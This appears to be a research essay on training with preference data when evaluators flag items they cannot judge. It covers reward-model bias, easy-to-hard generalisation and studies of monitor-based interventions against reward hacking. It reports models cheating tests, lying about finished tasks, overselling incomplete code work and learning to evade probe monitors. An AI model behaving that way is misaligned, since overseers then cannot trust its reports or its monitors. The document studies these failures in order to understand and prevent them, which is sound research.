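Later work finds that the problem persists in newer models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and looks for the source of these biases in widely used training data. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test that controls for style. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data.

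Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* why more data of the same kind would not help. They analyse direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, in a simplified setting where the policy's preferences are a weighted sum of features. The policy comes to rely on a surface feature if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with the features that determine the preference. Both conditions are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from it does not remove them. Excluding flagged items changes that distribution, and makes it worse if surface features are more reliable on easy pairs.

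As a remedy, Moya and colleagues add ties, pairs of responses that are equally good but differ on the surface. In the follow-up *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) make a tie by altering only the surface of a winning response and labelling either version the winner with equal probability. Training on a tie pushes the policy towards indifference between the two versions. The push is stronger the more the policy favours one of them, and zero if the policy is already indifferent.

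One argument against discarding pairs that evaluators found about equal, as Llama 3's developers did, is that such pairs can teach a model that length or polish alone doesn't make a response better. That argument doesn't extend to pairs that evaluators flag as beyond their competence. An evaluator who can't tell which of two proofs is right hasn't judged them equally good, and labelling the pair a tie would teach the model something false if one of them is wrong. There is also a limit to what ties can correct. In the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language account of the research, one person accepts that ties can reduce a model's reliance on what looks good at a glance but can't take it beyond what looks good to a careful evaluator.

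Some evidence favors exclusion. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a policy trained with a reward model that had seen only the "robust" pairs did better than one whose reward model had seen the full set. In a simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers gave between 10% and 80% of the pairs near-even odds of either response winning. The learned reward got worse as the share of these pairs grew, and the paper suggests filtering them out. But the simulation compares ambiguous data with clean data, while a developer who excludes items has to choose between ambiguous data and a smaller dataset with a different mix of tasks.

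At least part of the harm blamed on ambiguous pairs comes from labeling one response the winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that tied pairs made translation and summarization worse under standard direct preference optimization, which requires a winner, but not under variants that could record a tie.

### When the flag itself is wrong

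All of this assumes that flags are accurate, but evaluators sometimes flag items they could judge and sometimes fail to flag items they can't. Survey researchers have argued for decades about the same two errors in polls, where people may say "don't know" to avoid thinking or give an opinion they don't have.

*The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) reports nine experiments in three household surveys. Respondents with the least education were the most drawn to a "no opinion" option. Offering the option did not improve the quality of the remaining answers, which suggests that it mostly let people with real opinions avoid the work of stating them, rather than screening out people who had none. Many survey organisations stopped offering it.

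If evaluators flag tasks to save effort, the labels lost on hard tasks may be more accurate than the ones that remain. Suppose evaluators could have judged 120 of the 240 flagged hard tasks with a full hour for each, and 80% of those labels would have been right. Adding them to the labels from the 60 kept tasks would triple the number of labeled hard tasks and lower the error rate on them from 40% to 27%.

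Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, found strong evidence of the second error. They asked 4,810 Americans about eight political issues online and gave a random half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions. Respondents without the option skipped 10 questions out of 19,240. Those with it declined to answer 2,868 times (15%), and 38.5% of them chose "don't know" on the estate tax. Respondents who answered also felt more certain of their answers when they had the option.

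Forcing answers shifted the balance of opinion, averaged over the eight issues, by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. But among the respondents who knew least about politics, support for keeping the estate tax was close to 50% without the option and 39% with it, while the views of the best-informed barely changed. The overall average hid an error concentrated among those least able to answer, much as the 4% error rate does in the example. The effects may differ in size for paid evaluators, who have different incentives from poll respondents, and political opinions have no right answers to check against.

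Preference data show signs of the same problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that annotators often give ratings without holding a stable view, particularly on questions of value. When the researchers dropped the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent answers had been random noise around the right value, removing them should have changed much less.

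Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting answers with no real preference behind them, but they object to removing items merely because annotators disagree, since that also removes genuinely complex cases. Consistency checks also miss some errors. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check while measuring the wrong thing.

A low flag rate may mean that evaluators are competent, or that the instructions or the interface discouraged them from flagging, as when Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to press "can't tell" as little as possible. A high rate may reflect hard tasks or tired evaluators. To tell these explanations apart, a developer needs someone with more time or expertise to judge again a sample of the flagged items and a sample of the hard items that nobody flagged.

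## Does training on judgeable tasks carry over to the rest?

Excluding items that evaluators can't judge leaves fewer hard tasks in training, but the loss may be small if a policy that learns to do well on the tasks they can judge also does well on the rest. Easy-to-hard generalization is good behaviour on hard tasks that results from training only on easier ones. Two groups tested for it in language models in early 2024, and both found a good deal of it, though their models were small by 2026 standards.

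### Easy questions, hard tests

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared three versions of a model on the same hard questions. One version had learned from labelled easy questions, one from labelled hard questions, and one had seen no labelled examples at all. Their measure is the "supervision gap recovered":

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

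Each term is a version's accuracy on the hard questions. An SGR of 100% means easy labels were as useful as hard ones, and zero means they were no more useful than having no labels.

The questions came from four public datasets: grade-school science, high-school and college mathematics and science, yes/no trivia that requires several facts, and arithmetic word problems. People disagree about what makes a question hard, so the researchers measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were human measures, including school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps, and the seventh was how much trouble models had with the question. The researchers mainly used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They gave it labelled examples by putting eight or ten in the prompt, fitting a simple classifier to its internal states, or lightly fine-tuning it on 160 examples.

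With examples in the prompt, the SGR was between 70% and 100% on every human measure. For the science and college questions, it made no difference whether the examples were easy or hard. Fine-tuning gave similar results except on the word problems, where training on easy ones carried over less well to hard ones.

The SGR can be high even when labels help little. Suppose a model gets 40% of hard questions right without labels, 44% after easy labels and 45% after hard ones. The SGR is 80%, but even the hard labels added only five points. Hase and colleagues think that the models had already learned most of the relevant knowledge in pretraining and that a few labelled examples brought it out. They don't claim to have taught the models entirely new skills. Reinforcement learning on a large set of tasks is meant to teach such skills, so their result may not carry over to it.

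Their most direct test of exclusion compared cleaner labels on easy questions with noisier labels on hard ones. They assumed that hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, which is plausible because they cite an estimate that experts are at most 72% accurate on one set of difficult graduate-level science questions. On the college questions, easy labels gave better results once 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Easy labels also gave better results more often than not when the budget was fixed and hard labels cost twice as much. If the simulated errors were random, the comparison made hard labels look better than they would in practice, because evaluators judging questions beyond their competence tend to err in the same direction.

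However, the experiment used labels for either easy items or hard ones, not both. A developer deciding whether to exclude flagged items has the easy labels either way, and needs to know whether adding doubtful labels for hard items would help or hurt.

Transfer also weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. The researchers tested models on college questions after giving them much easier examples in the prompt. The SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science questions and 57% with third-grade ones. This is still encouraging for exclusion, because the drop was gentle and few developers would have to rely on transfer from third-grade to college material.

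Hase and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the study. They could score the hard questions only because people had already answered them reliably, so the results may not hold for problems that nobody can label, such as open scientific questions. They also couldn't rule out that the test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data. Critics noted that questions from two of the datasets circulate on the web, often with their answers, so a model that seems to generalise may be reproducing memorised answers. They also asked whether the effect would hold for other gaps between easy and hard, and observed that in some settings the model with no labels beat the one trained on third-grade questions. Hase responded that it isn't clear which tasks this kind of research should use, or whether it matters that pretraining data contain information relevant to the test.

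### A reward model beyond its own labels

A reward model still scores the kinds of item that were excluded from its training data. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They kept the solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Their reward models learned to judge solutions from the easy levels alone and then scored attempts at the hard ones.

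The idea rests on the common observation that checking a solution is easier than finding one. If so, an evaluator trained on easy problems may generalize to harder ones better than a solver trained on them. Sun and colleagues found some support for this when they had a model write many solutions to each problem and vote on the answer, weighting each vote by the reward model's score. This beat a plain majority vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test, compared with 46.0% for a plain vote over 256 solutions, so some of the difference may come from the extra solutions.

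The reinforcement learning results are less clear. The table gives the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models on the same test.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions, easy levels only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Imitating solutions, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Easy-level imitation, then PPO on easy problems, rewarding final answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
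| Easy-level imitation, then PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Easy-level imitation, then DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Easy-level imitation, then DPO on all problems | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO is the direct preference optimization described earlier, which the researchers ran in several rounds. They emphasise that their best models scored 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier method trained on all five levels.

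Nearly all of that gain came from easy problems. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 rose by 9.7 points over the easy-level starting point, and accuracy on levels 4 and 5 rose by 1.1 points. Judging from the overall scores, about 260 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the models solved about three more of them. In a second set of runs, which used PRM800K's human step labels, the best method raised accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy levels and from 12.2% to 14.9% on the hard ones.

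The last row suggests a risk in letting a reward model score problems its labels never covered. When DPO training also included the hard problems, with the reward model as their only source of reward, accuracy on them fell from 16.0% to 10.7%, or about 14 problems. PPO did not show a similar drop. But imitating solutions at every level gave no better accuracy on hard problems than imitating solutions to easy ones, so perhaps these small models couldn't learn much about hard problems from any source.

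Sun and colleagues also tried the method on programming. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model and a reward model on introductory problems, then had the reward model pick the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. Compared with generating one program per problem, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems solved from 0 to 3 in 100.

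Like Hase and colleagues, they measured hardness on tasks with known answers and assumed that labels on easy tasks were good. Another limitation, when applying this to exclusion, is that flagged items often differ in kind, not only in difficulty, from the ones evaluators keep. A level-4 algebra problem looks much like a level-3 one, and the same test of correctness applies to both. A strategy memo shares neither the format nor the test, so a policy could easily learn to treat it differently.

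### Supervision from unfamiliar ground

Later research on weak-to-strong training is less reassuring. In the early experiments, all the data came from one source, so the weak model labelled the kind of data it had trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had the weak model label unfamiliar data, much like a radiologist reading scans from a different type of machine.

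On ordinary photographs, a weak image classifier was right 54.9% of the time. A strong model trained on its labels reached 66.8%, compared with 74.5% when trained on true labels, so it recovered about 61% of the gap. The researchers then tested photographs with 19 kinds of distortion that the weak model had not trained on. For 11 of the 19, the strong model was less accurate than the weak model. They also tried wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from a new hospital and satellite images from a different period. Averaged over these, the strong model beat the weak model by only 1.1 points when trained on its labels, but would have beaten it by more than 35 points if trained on true labels.

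The effect was weaker on text. One strong model recovered 30% of the gap on product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers and 53% on reviews from familiar ones. The strong model recovered about 22% when the weak model had learned to judge helpfulness and then labelled harmlessness, and 23% when the weak model had trained on harmlessness. But the unfamiliar settings had more training examples (three times as many in the harmlessness case), which probably hid part of the loss.

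These experiments don't exclude any items, and the shift is in what the labeller knows. They could even support exclusion, since they show what happens when an evaluator labels items outside its competence without flagging them. But they also undermine the hope, which defenders of exclusion might hold, that a capable model will fill in whatever its supervision lacks. The models did this when labeller and learner dealt with the same kind of data, but often failed to when they didn't.

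Part of the study comes close to testing exclusion. The researchers used several weak labellers and picked out the images on which all of them agreed. Training on those images alone gave an average accuracy of 50.1%, slightly better than the 49.8% from training on all images with equal trust in each labeller. The best result, 52.0%, came from starting with the agreed images and then adding the rest while the strong model learned which labellers to rely on. The differences are small, but dropping the disputed images did not lower accuracy, and adding them back this way raised it.

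### Mathematics as a natural test

Mathematics offers a test on a much larger scale. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a program can compute, and the simplest one for a mathematics problem is whether the final answer matches. Proofs have no final answer to match, so developers largely left them out, without anyone having to flag them individually. In the terms of the last section, proofs had almost no coverage, while the closely related problems with final answers had plenty.

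If good behaviour carried over fully, a model that excelled at problems with numerical answers should also have written decent proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so the models couldn't have seen them. Eleven models attempted each problem four times. Four judges with olympiad experience graded the proofs on the contest's seven-point scale, with two judges for each problem.

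Leading models were by then close to perfect on many answer-only tests, including the AIME, the contest students take to qualify for the olympiad. On the proofs, the best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, three others scored between 8.0 and 10.3, and the other seven scored 2.0 or less. Only one of the 168 solutions those seven models wrote earned full marks. Three of the top four models, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.3), came out after the problems were public, so their scores may be inflated.

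The olympiad is also harder than the AIME, so the gap in scores does not by itself show that a lack of proof training caused it. The kinds of mistakes the models made are better evidence. They were generally good at algebra and arithmetic, which answer-checking does train, but poor at justifying their steps. They skipped steps that mattered, sometimes calling them trivial, and assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would hold in general, which is a decent strategy when only the final number counts.

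The influence of training was unusually clear in one model, QwQ. Developers usually tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. The fifth problem asks for every positive integer with a certain property. QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify, but then reasoned that it should give a single integer and boxed 2.

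Scores rose quickly afterwards. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that two systems scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. One was an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI, whose proofs were graded by former medallists. The other was Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, whose result was officially certified. The scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from supervising proofs in training.

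*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes one way to move beyond rewards for final answers. The developers trained a model to find faults in proofs and added a second check on whether those faults were real, since the model sometimes invented them. They then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. As its proofs became harder to verify, they spent more computing power on checking them and used the results to improve the checker, without human labels. The paper reports strong results on competition problems.

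By 2026, published recipes could produce similar results. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially entered that year's IMO and scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Model-based graders had credited its proofs of those two problems, and only the official human graders saw that they fell short. The remaining errors were ones the automated graders had missed, the same pattern earlier sections described for human evaluators.

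Models that had trained mostly on checkable answers wrote poor proofs, and proof scores rose once developers found ways to grade proofs. This history seems to support the critics of exclusion, but over the same period the models themselves also improved and developers used far more computation on each attempt. The Nemotron system generated about 707 million tokens (word fragments) and used 1,464 GPU-hours to find its six proofs.

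The software around a model matters as well. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) ran several models on the 2026 IMO problems, once in their own developers' tools and once in the AutoFyn system, which manages a model's repeated attempts at a task. GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points in its developer's tools to 32.0 in AutoFyn, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 and Claude Fable 5 solved everything in both. AI auditors graded these proofs and three former medallists reviewed the audits, so the scores are not official. Still, GLM 5.2 gained about as many points from software alone as the best model scored in total on the 2025 olympiad proofs. None of these results compares two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training included proofs, so they don't show how much of the rise came from proof grading.

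Closing the gap is also easier in mathematics, because experts agree on what makes a proof correct and, given enough time, can usually tell whether a given proof meets that standard. For tasks with no agreed criterion, it is less clear what a DeepSeek-style checker would learn to check.

### Skill, honesty and effort

In the olympiad study, the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have. Petrov and colleagues mention only two notable exceptions, both attempts by OpenAI's o3 on the second problem, in which it conceded that it couldn't give a rigorous solution. A failed proof is a much bigger problem when the model claims success than when it admits failure. The two 2024 studies of easy-to-hard generalization scored only accuracy, so they didn't test whether models admit their failures.

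Skill and honesty may carry over differently because of how final-answer rewards work. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A policy that admits it can't solve a problem gets 0, while one that guesses confidently with a one-in-ten chance of being right gets 0.1 on average. Guessing always does at least as well as admitting failure, so training favours it, even though every item was judged and every label was correct. If the policy then claims success on proofs it can't do, it has carried over the bad habit of confident guessing from the judged tasks.

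Excluding proofs from training removes chances to correct the habit of falsely claiming success, though it doesn't cause the habit. An evaluator who read the proofs could mark down a false claim, but if the proofs are left out, the habit learned from answer-checking persists.

A policy might also learn to work hard only on tasks that affect its reward, if it can tell them apart from the tasks that developers exclude. Stopping halfway on a task with a reliable check usually leads to failure and a low reward, but stopping halfway on an excluded task has no consequence. The policy's effort on an excluded task therefore depends on whether it treats the task as similar to those on which effort was rewarded. The MATH and question-answering experiments could not detect this problem because their easy and hard tasks looked alike.

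Impossible tasks separate honesty from skill, because no model can solve them and the right response is to say so. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites two results from developers' own safety reports. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. The paper treats these results as the extreme case of behaviour that appears to get worse as tasks get harder.

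These figures show that such dishonesty is common, but they are poor evidence that exclusion causes it. Coding tasks with automatic tests are among the easiest to judge, so developers have good reason not to exclude them from training. A model that cheats on tests may well have learned to do so on tasks where cheating earned a reward. The figures also include no comparison with a model whose training treated unjudgeable items differently. The two percentages can't be used to rank the two models, because one measures attempts to cheat and the other measures lying about the result.

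Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reports a wider range of such behaviour in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He writes that AI models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. They do so mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. He finds that they barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check.

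In one of his examples, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once and be interrupted partway. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the model described leaving the old versions in use as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When he asked whether it had made the conversion, it said no. So it evidently had the information for an honest report but left it out of the summary.

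Greenblatt says his evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and impressions from other users. He often gives models very hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for long periods, which he expects makes these problems more common than in ordinary use. He also isn't sure how much is misbehaviour and how much is lack of ability. We can't estimate from his account how often any of these behaviours occur in general use, and he didn't compare tasks that differed only in how easy they were to check.

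He mainly blames the overselling on flawed grading during training on hard-to-check tasks, which he guesses rewarded models for skipping the harder parts. If he is right, the overselling comes from bad labels on tasks that stayed in training, and excluding those tasks might have prevented some of it. He suspects that the lack of effort on very hard-to-check tasks has partly separate causes. That behaviour looks more like an effect of leaving such tasks out, though bad grading could also cause it.

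He also gives about a 70% chance that the specific problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, or will at least stop being among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they will be virtually gone. Both forecasts concern tasks about as hard to check as the ones he was using. But he thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist on tasks where human experts often disagree, automatic checks don't help, and checking an answer may be little easier than producing one. Those are also the tasks that evaluators have the most reason to flag.

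Some AI developers hope that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will eventually improve the uncheckable ones too. For example, models already write well, even though writing has no automatic test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* disputes this example because people can judge most writing reliably, so models could have learned it from human feedback or similar tasks, without any transfer from mathematics or code. It calls writing a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise, and says the real test is whether models do well on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

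A developer who leaves out tasks that evaluators can't judge has to rely on training from other tasks carrying over. Suppose the developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but evaluators can't reliably judge such designs. The developer might instead train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score. Learning to do this could teach the model a lot about what makes models behave honestly. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the model will learn to predict poor measures, and its good scores won't reveal the problem. This is one reason some researchers would rather train directly on the hard tasks, even though they are hard to judge.

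## Does exclusion reward outputs that avoid the flag?

Exclusion leaves some tasks unpractised, and it might also teach the policy to avoid or attract the flag. If unflagged outputs do better in training than flagged ones, the policy will drift towards avoiding the flag, whether or not its answers improve. It could also drift towards answers that nobody can judge.

A task-level flag causes neither drift, because it applies equally to every answer to the task. An output-level flag can cause either one, depending on how the training code handles excluded outputs.

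### The arithmetic of one hard task

Take an invented task on which the evaluator judges 20% of the policy's outputs good (reward 1) and 40% bad (reward 0), and flags the other 40%. As a simple model of one training step, let

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(advantage)

and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Real algorithms take smaller steps.

A dropped output contributes nothing to the update, which is equivalent to an advantage of zero. Training therefore treats it as average, better than a judged failure and worse than a judged success. How favorable this treatment is depends on the baseline.

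| Treatment of flagged outputs | Baseline | Advantages (good, bad, flagged) | Good after one step | Bad after one step | Flagged after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, baseline from this task's judged outputs | 0.33 | +0.67, −0.33, 0 | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Drop, baseline from the whole dataset | 0.70 | +0.30, −0.70, 0 | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| Score as 0 | 0.20 | +0.80, −0.20, −0.20 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
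| Penalise with −1 | −0.20 | +1.20, +0.20, −0.80 | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Imitate approved outputs only | none | none | towards 100% | towards 0% | towards 0% |

When the baseline comes from the task's own judged outputs, those outputs have an average advantage of zero. The flagged outputs do too, so neither group tends to grow much at the other's expense. The flagged share falls from 40% to 37% because the step is large, and exp() raises winners by more than it lowers losers. With many tiny steps, good outputs would gradually replace bad ones and the flagged share would stay at 40%.

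A baseline computed from the whole dataset is higher, at 0.70, because most tasks are easier than this one. The judged outputs here average 0.33, so training lowers their total probability and raises that of the flagged outputs. In general, dropped outputs gain probability until the judged outputs on their task average above the baseline, then lose it. If we repeat the step, the flagged share is still 46% after the second round and then falls, because by then most of the judged outputs are good.

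The flagged share rises for longer on a harder task. Suppose the evaluator judges 1% of outputs good and 59% bad, and flags 40%. The flagged share then climbs to 86% over five steps before it starts to fall. A real algorithm learns only from the outputs it samples, and by that point it would be dropping most of them, so it might sample too few good ones to recover. Some algorithms, including PPO, use a learned estimate of the expected reward as their baseline. That estimate may be poor on hard tasks if few of them received a judgement, so the result could fall anywhere between the two cases.

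If flagged outputs score 0, the same as judged failures, the share of flagged outputs falls to 30%. Penalising them reduces it to 13% but, as in the earlier example, slightly reinforces outputs that the evaluator recognises as bad. If the policy can't yet produce anything good on a task, a penalty makes a recognisable failure the best available result.

Training a policy to copy approved outputs involves no baseline, so making those outputs more likely makes all others less likely, including both flagged and bad outputs. Leaving flagged outputs out therefore treats them like wrong answers in imitation training, whereas it is close to neutral in training that uses a baseline.

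All of this assumes that the policy is trained directly on the evaluator's judgements. If it is trained on a reward model's scores instead, the scores the model extrapolates to flagged outputs determine whether the policy is pushed toward or away from them.

### How far a neutral option can spread

Dropping outputs while scoring the rest against a dataset-wide baseline closely resembles the scoring in experiments on models that may decline to answer. In the example, a good output gains 0.3 relative to a dropped one, and a bad output loses 0.7. These rewards are proportional to scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −2.33 for a wrong answer. Under either scheme, a judged output scores above 0 on average only if it has more than a 70% chance of being good.

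*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards of this kind. The results depended on whether the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded a critical size. With a penalty a quarter of that size, the model declined 1% of held-out problems in one run and 3% in another, compared with 2% before training. With a penalty four times that size, it declined at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

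When the penalty was slightly above the critical size, the model declined selectively: it declined 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times out of eight, and 1% of the rest. At the largest penalty, it also declined problems on which answering would clearly have been better. Similarly, a policy that had learned to produce unjudgeable answers on hard tasks could begin producing them on easy ones. But the parallel is loose, because the model can decline by writing a fixed phrase, whereas a policy has no such reliable way to get its output flagged. I expect any such drift to be slower.

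### Escaping the flag by doing less

Outputs that avoid the flag are sometimes better. A policy that breaks a proof into steps the evaluator can follow will attract fewer flags, and its proofs will be more useful. But a policy can also attract fewer flags by using a standard approach that fails instead of an unfamiliar one that works, or by leaving out the part of the task that is hard to judge.

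Suppose a task has five parts, and the score is the share of judged parts that are right. The policy always gets four parts right and gets the fifth right 40% of the time. If it attempts everything, it scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 on average. If it skips the fifth part and the evaluator leaves missing parts out of the score, it scores 1. If missing parts counted as failures, skipping the part would score 0.8, less than attempting it. If the evaluator leaves out missing parts and also flags and drops every attempt at the fifth part, the policy scores 1 whether it attempts or skips that part, so even a slight reward for finishing early would favour skipping it.

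Greenblatt describes something similar in the Redwood Research post. He guesses that grading rewarded models for skipping the harder parts of tasks, and says a program couldn't easily check those parts. He also suspects that training favoured silently leaving out parts where a failure would be obvious.

The guess fits the arithmetic, but he infers it from behaviour and did not see the training. He also suggests that some of the skipping may have come from Claude Opus 4.5 learning to wrap up before it ran out of context (the amount of text it can work with at once), since it often finished just before that limit. Opus 4.6, which has a much larger context, was significantly better, although he attributes only part of the practical improvement to the extra room. Even if his guess is right, the fault lies in scoring that ignores omissions, and an evaluator could score that way without flagging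 anything.

### Experiments with flags for suspected cheating

In the nearest controlled experiments, a monitor (a second system that examines each output) flags suspected cheating or lying. These experiments do not use competence flags, which mean "I cannot judge this".

Results about suspected cheating have limited relevance to competence flags. Suspected cheating is evidence that an output is bad, so dropping it loses little and penalising it is usually fair. A competence flag is much weaker evidence of quality, so penalising flagged outputs would punish good and bad ones alike. Dropping a cheating output also removes a reward it did not deserve, but an output that nobody could judge had no reward to remove.

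A dropped output is excluded from the baseline and gets no direct update. The policy can also learn to change its flag rate if its choice of output affects the flag. Both points hold whatever the reason for the flag.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares dropping flagged outputs, which it calls screening, with penalising them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, mainly on programming problems. A working program earned 3 points, and code that merely compiled earned 0.5. They deliberately built a flaw into the test setup that let a program get full marks without solving the problem. Each setup had ten runs of 400 training steps, with 16 outputs for each of 16 problems per step. They counted a run as cheating once its cheating outputs outnumbered its correct ones or its correctness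 collapsed. Without a monitor, every run cheated.

The baseline for each output came from the other outputs on the same problem, excluding dropped ones. In the worked example, this is why the flagged share stays roughly the same.

### What dropping prevented

In the most informative test, the monitor identified cheating outputs perfectly and training dropped them all, yet cheating still broke out in four of the ten runs. Wong and colleagues attribute this to related behaviour outside their definition of cheating, such as failed attempts to cheat and attempts that accompanied a correct solution. These outputs stayed in training and came to dominate it in the run that the paper illustrates, and training gave the policy no signal that cheating was the problem. Similarly, dropping outputs that evaluators flag as beyond their competence may not discourage the habits that produce them, because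 milder versions of those habits stay in training.

The team's preliminary results, posted in December 2025, were more favourable. With perfect flags, dropping left an average cheating rate of 0.9% and penalties left roughly zero. Those experiments had only three runs per setup and half as many training steps, so the later result deserves more weight.

The two accounts also differ on imperfect monitors, one of which was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In the preliminary results, the model cheated in none of the three runs that penalized outputs the probe flagged, and in one of the three that dropped them. In the 2026 paper, the model cheated in most runs that used a probe and a penalty. Much of this discrepancy is probably due to how the probes were trained. The earlier probe was trained on cheating on the same kind of programming problems, while the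 paper's main probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. When the researchers trained a probe on cheating from the same environment, it suppressed cheating there too.

Wong and colleagues find one clear advantage for dropping. Under penalties, the model's internal activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score, and dropping prevented this entirely. But the model still cheated in some runs, because the probe had missed certain kinds of cheating from the start. With a language model as the monitor, dropping had no benefit over penalties. They therefore recommend dropping only when the monitor is a probe, although their preliminary results had favoured penalties overall.

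Dropping also shrinks the batch. If the monitor flags 12 of the 16 outputs on a problem, one missed cheat makes up a quarter of the remaining outputs instead of a sixteenth. If it flags 15, the one remaining output is its own baseline, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. In one of the preliminary runs, the monitor eventually flagged more than half of all outputs, and the few cheats it missed gained influence as the other outputs were dropped. Competence flags would have the same effect on hard tasks, where an occasional confident misjudgement would count for more as the flag rate rose.

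High flag rates are not always costly. In a second environment, the model answered patients' questions and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The researchers set a probe's threshold low enough that, on held-out data, it flagged 75% of the answers that agreed with a wrong suggestion and 48% of the others. Dropping flagged answers at that threshold, along with training on easier questions, cut cheating by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, even though many of the dropped answers were harmless. This supports the defenders of exclusion, although nothing suggests that those harmless answers were the only source of some skill, as excluded hard tasks can be.

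### What penalties taught

Weak penalties did little to stop cheating. Stronger ones suppressed it more often but made the policy more likely to learn to avoid the flag. With the strongest penalty, which rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs collapsed into outputs that made no serious attempt at the problem. In the collapsed run that the researchers examined, nearly all of the flags were false alarms. On problems where most outputs drew a penalty, an unflagged non-answer scored best because it avoided the penalty, just as judged failures gain under the penalty in the worked example. Overall, only 12 of 670 runs collapsed.

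One run in these experiments came closest to pure flag avoidance. The researchers used a low threshold with a penalty, and the probe flagged about 60% of outputs early in training. The model never took up cheating, so all those flags were false. By the end, the flag rate was near zero, but the probe caught only 48% of a set of known cheats, down from 89% before the run. The policy had learned to avoid the flag, which became much less informative as a result. If developers penalised competence flags, a falling flag rate would be equally hard to interpret. It could mean that answers had become clearer, or that evaluators no longer noticed what they were failing to follow.

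The pattern of a monitor's errors also mattered. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, simulated monitors that were wrong at random 10% or 30% of the time matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training, because a policy can't learn to exploit random errors. Competence flags are far from random, since they depend on the field, the length of an answer and how familiar its approach looks, all of which a policy can influence to some degree.

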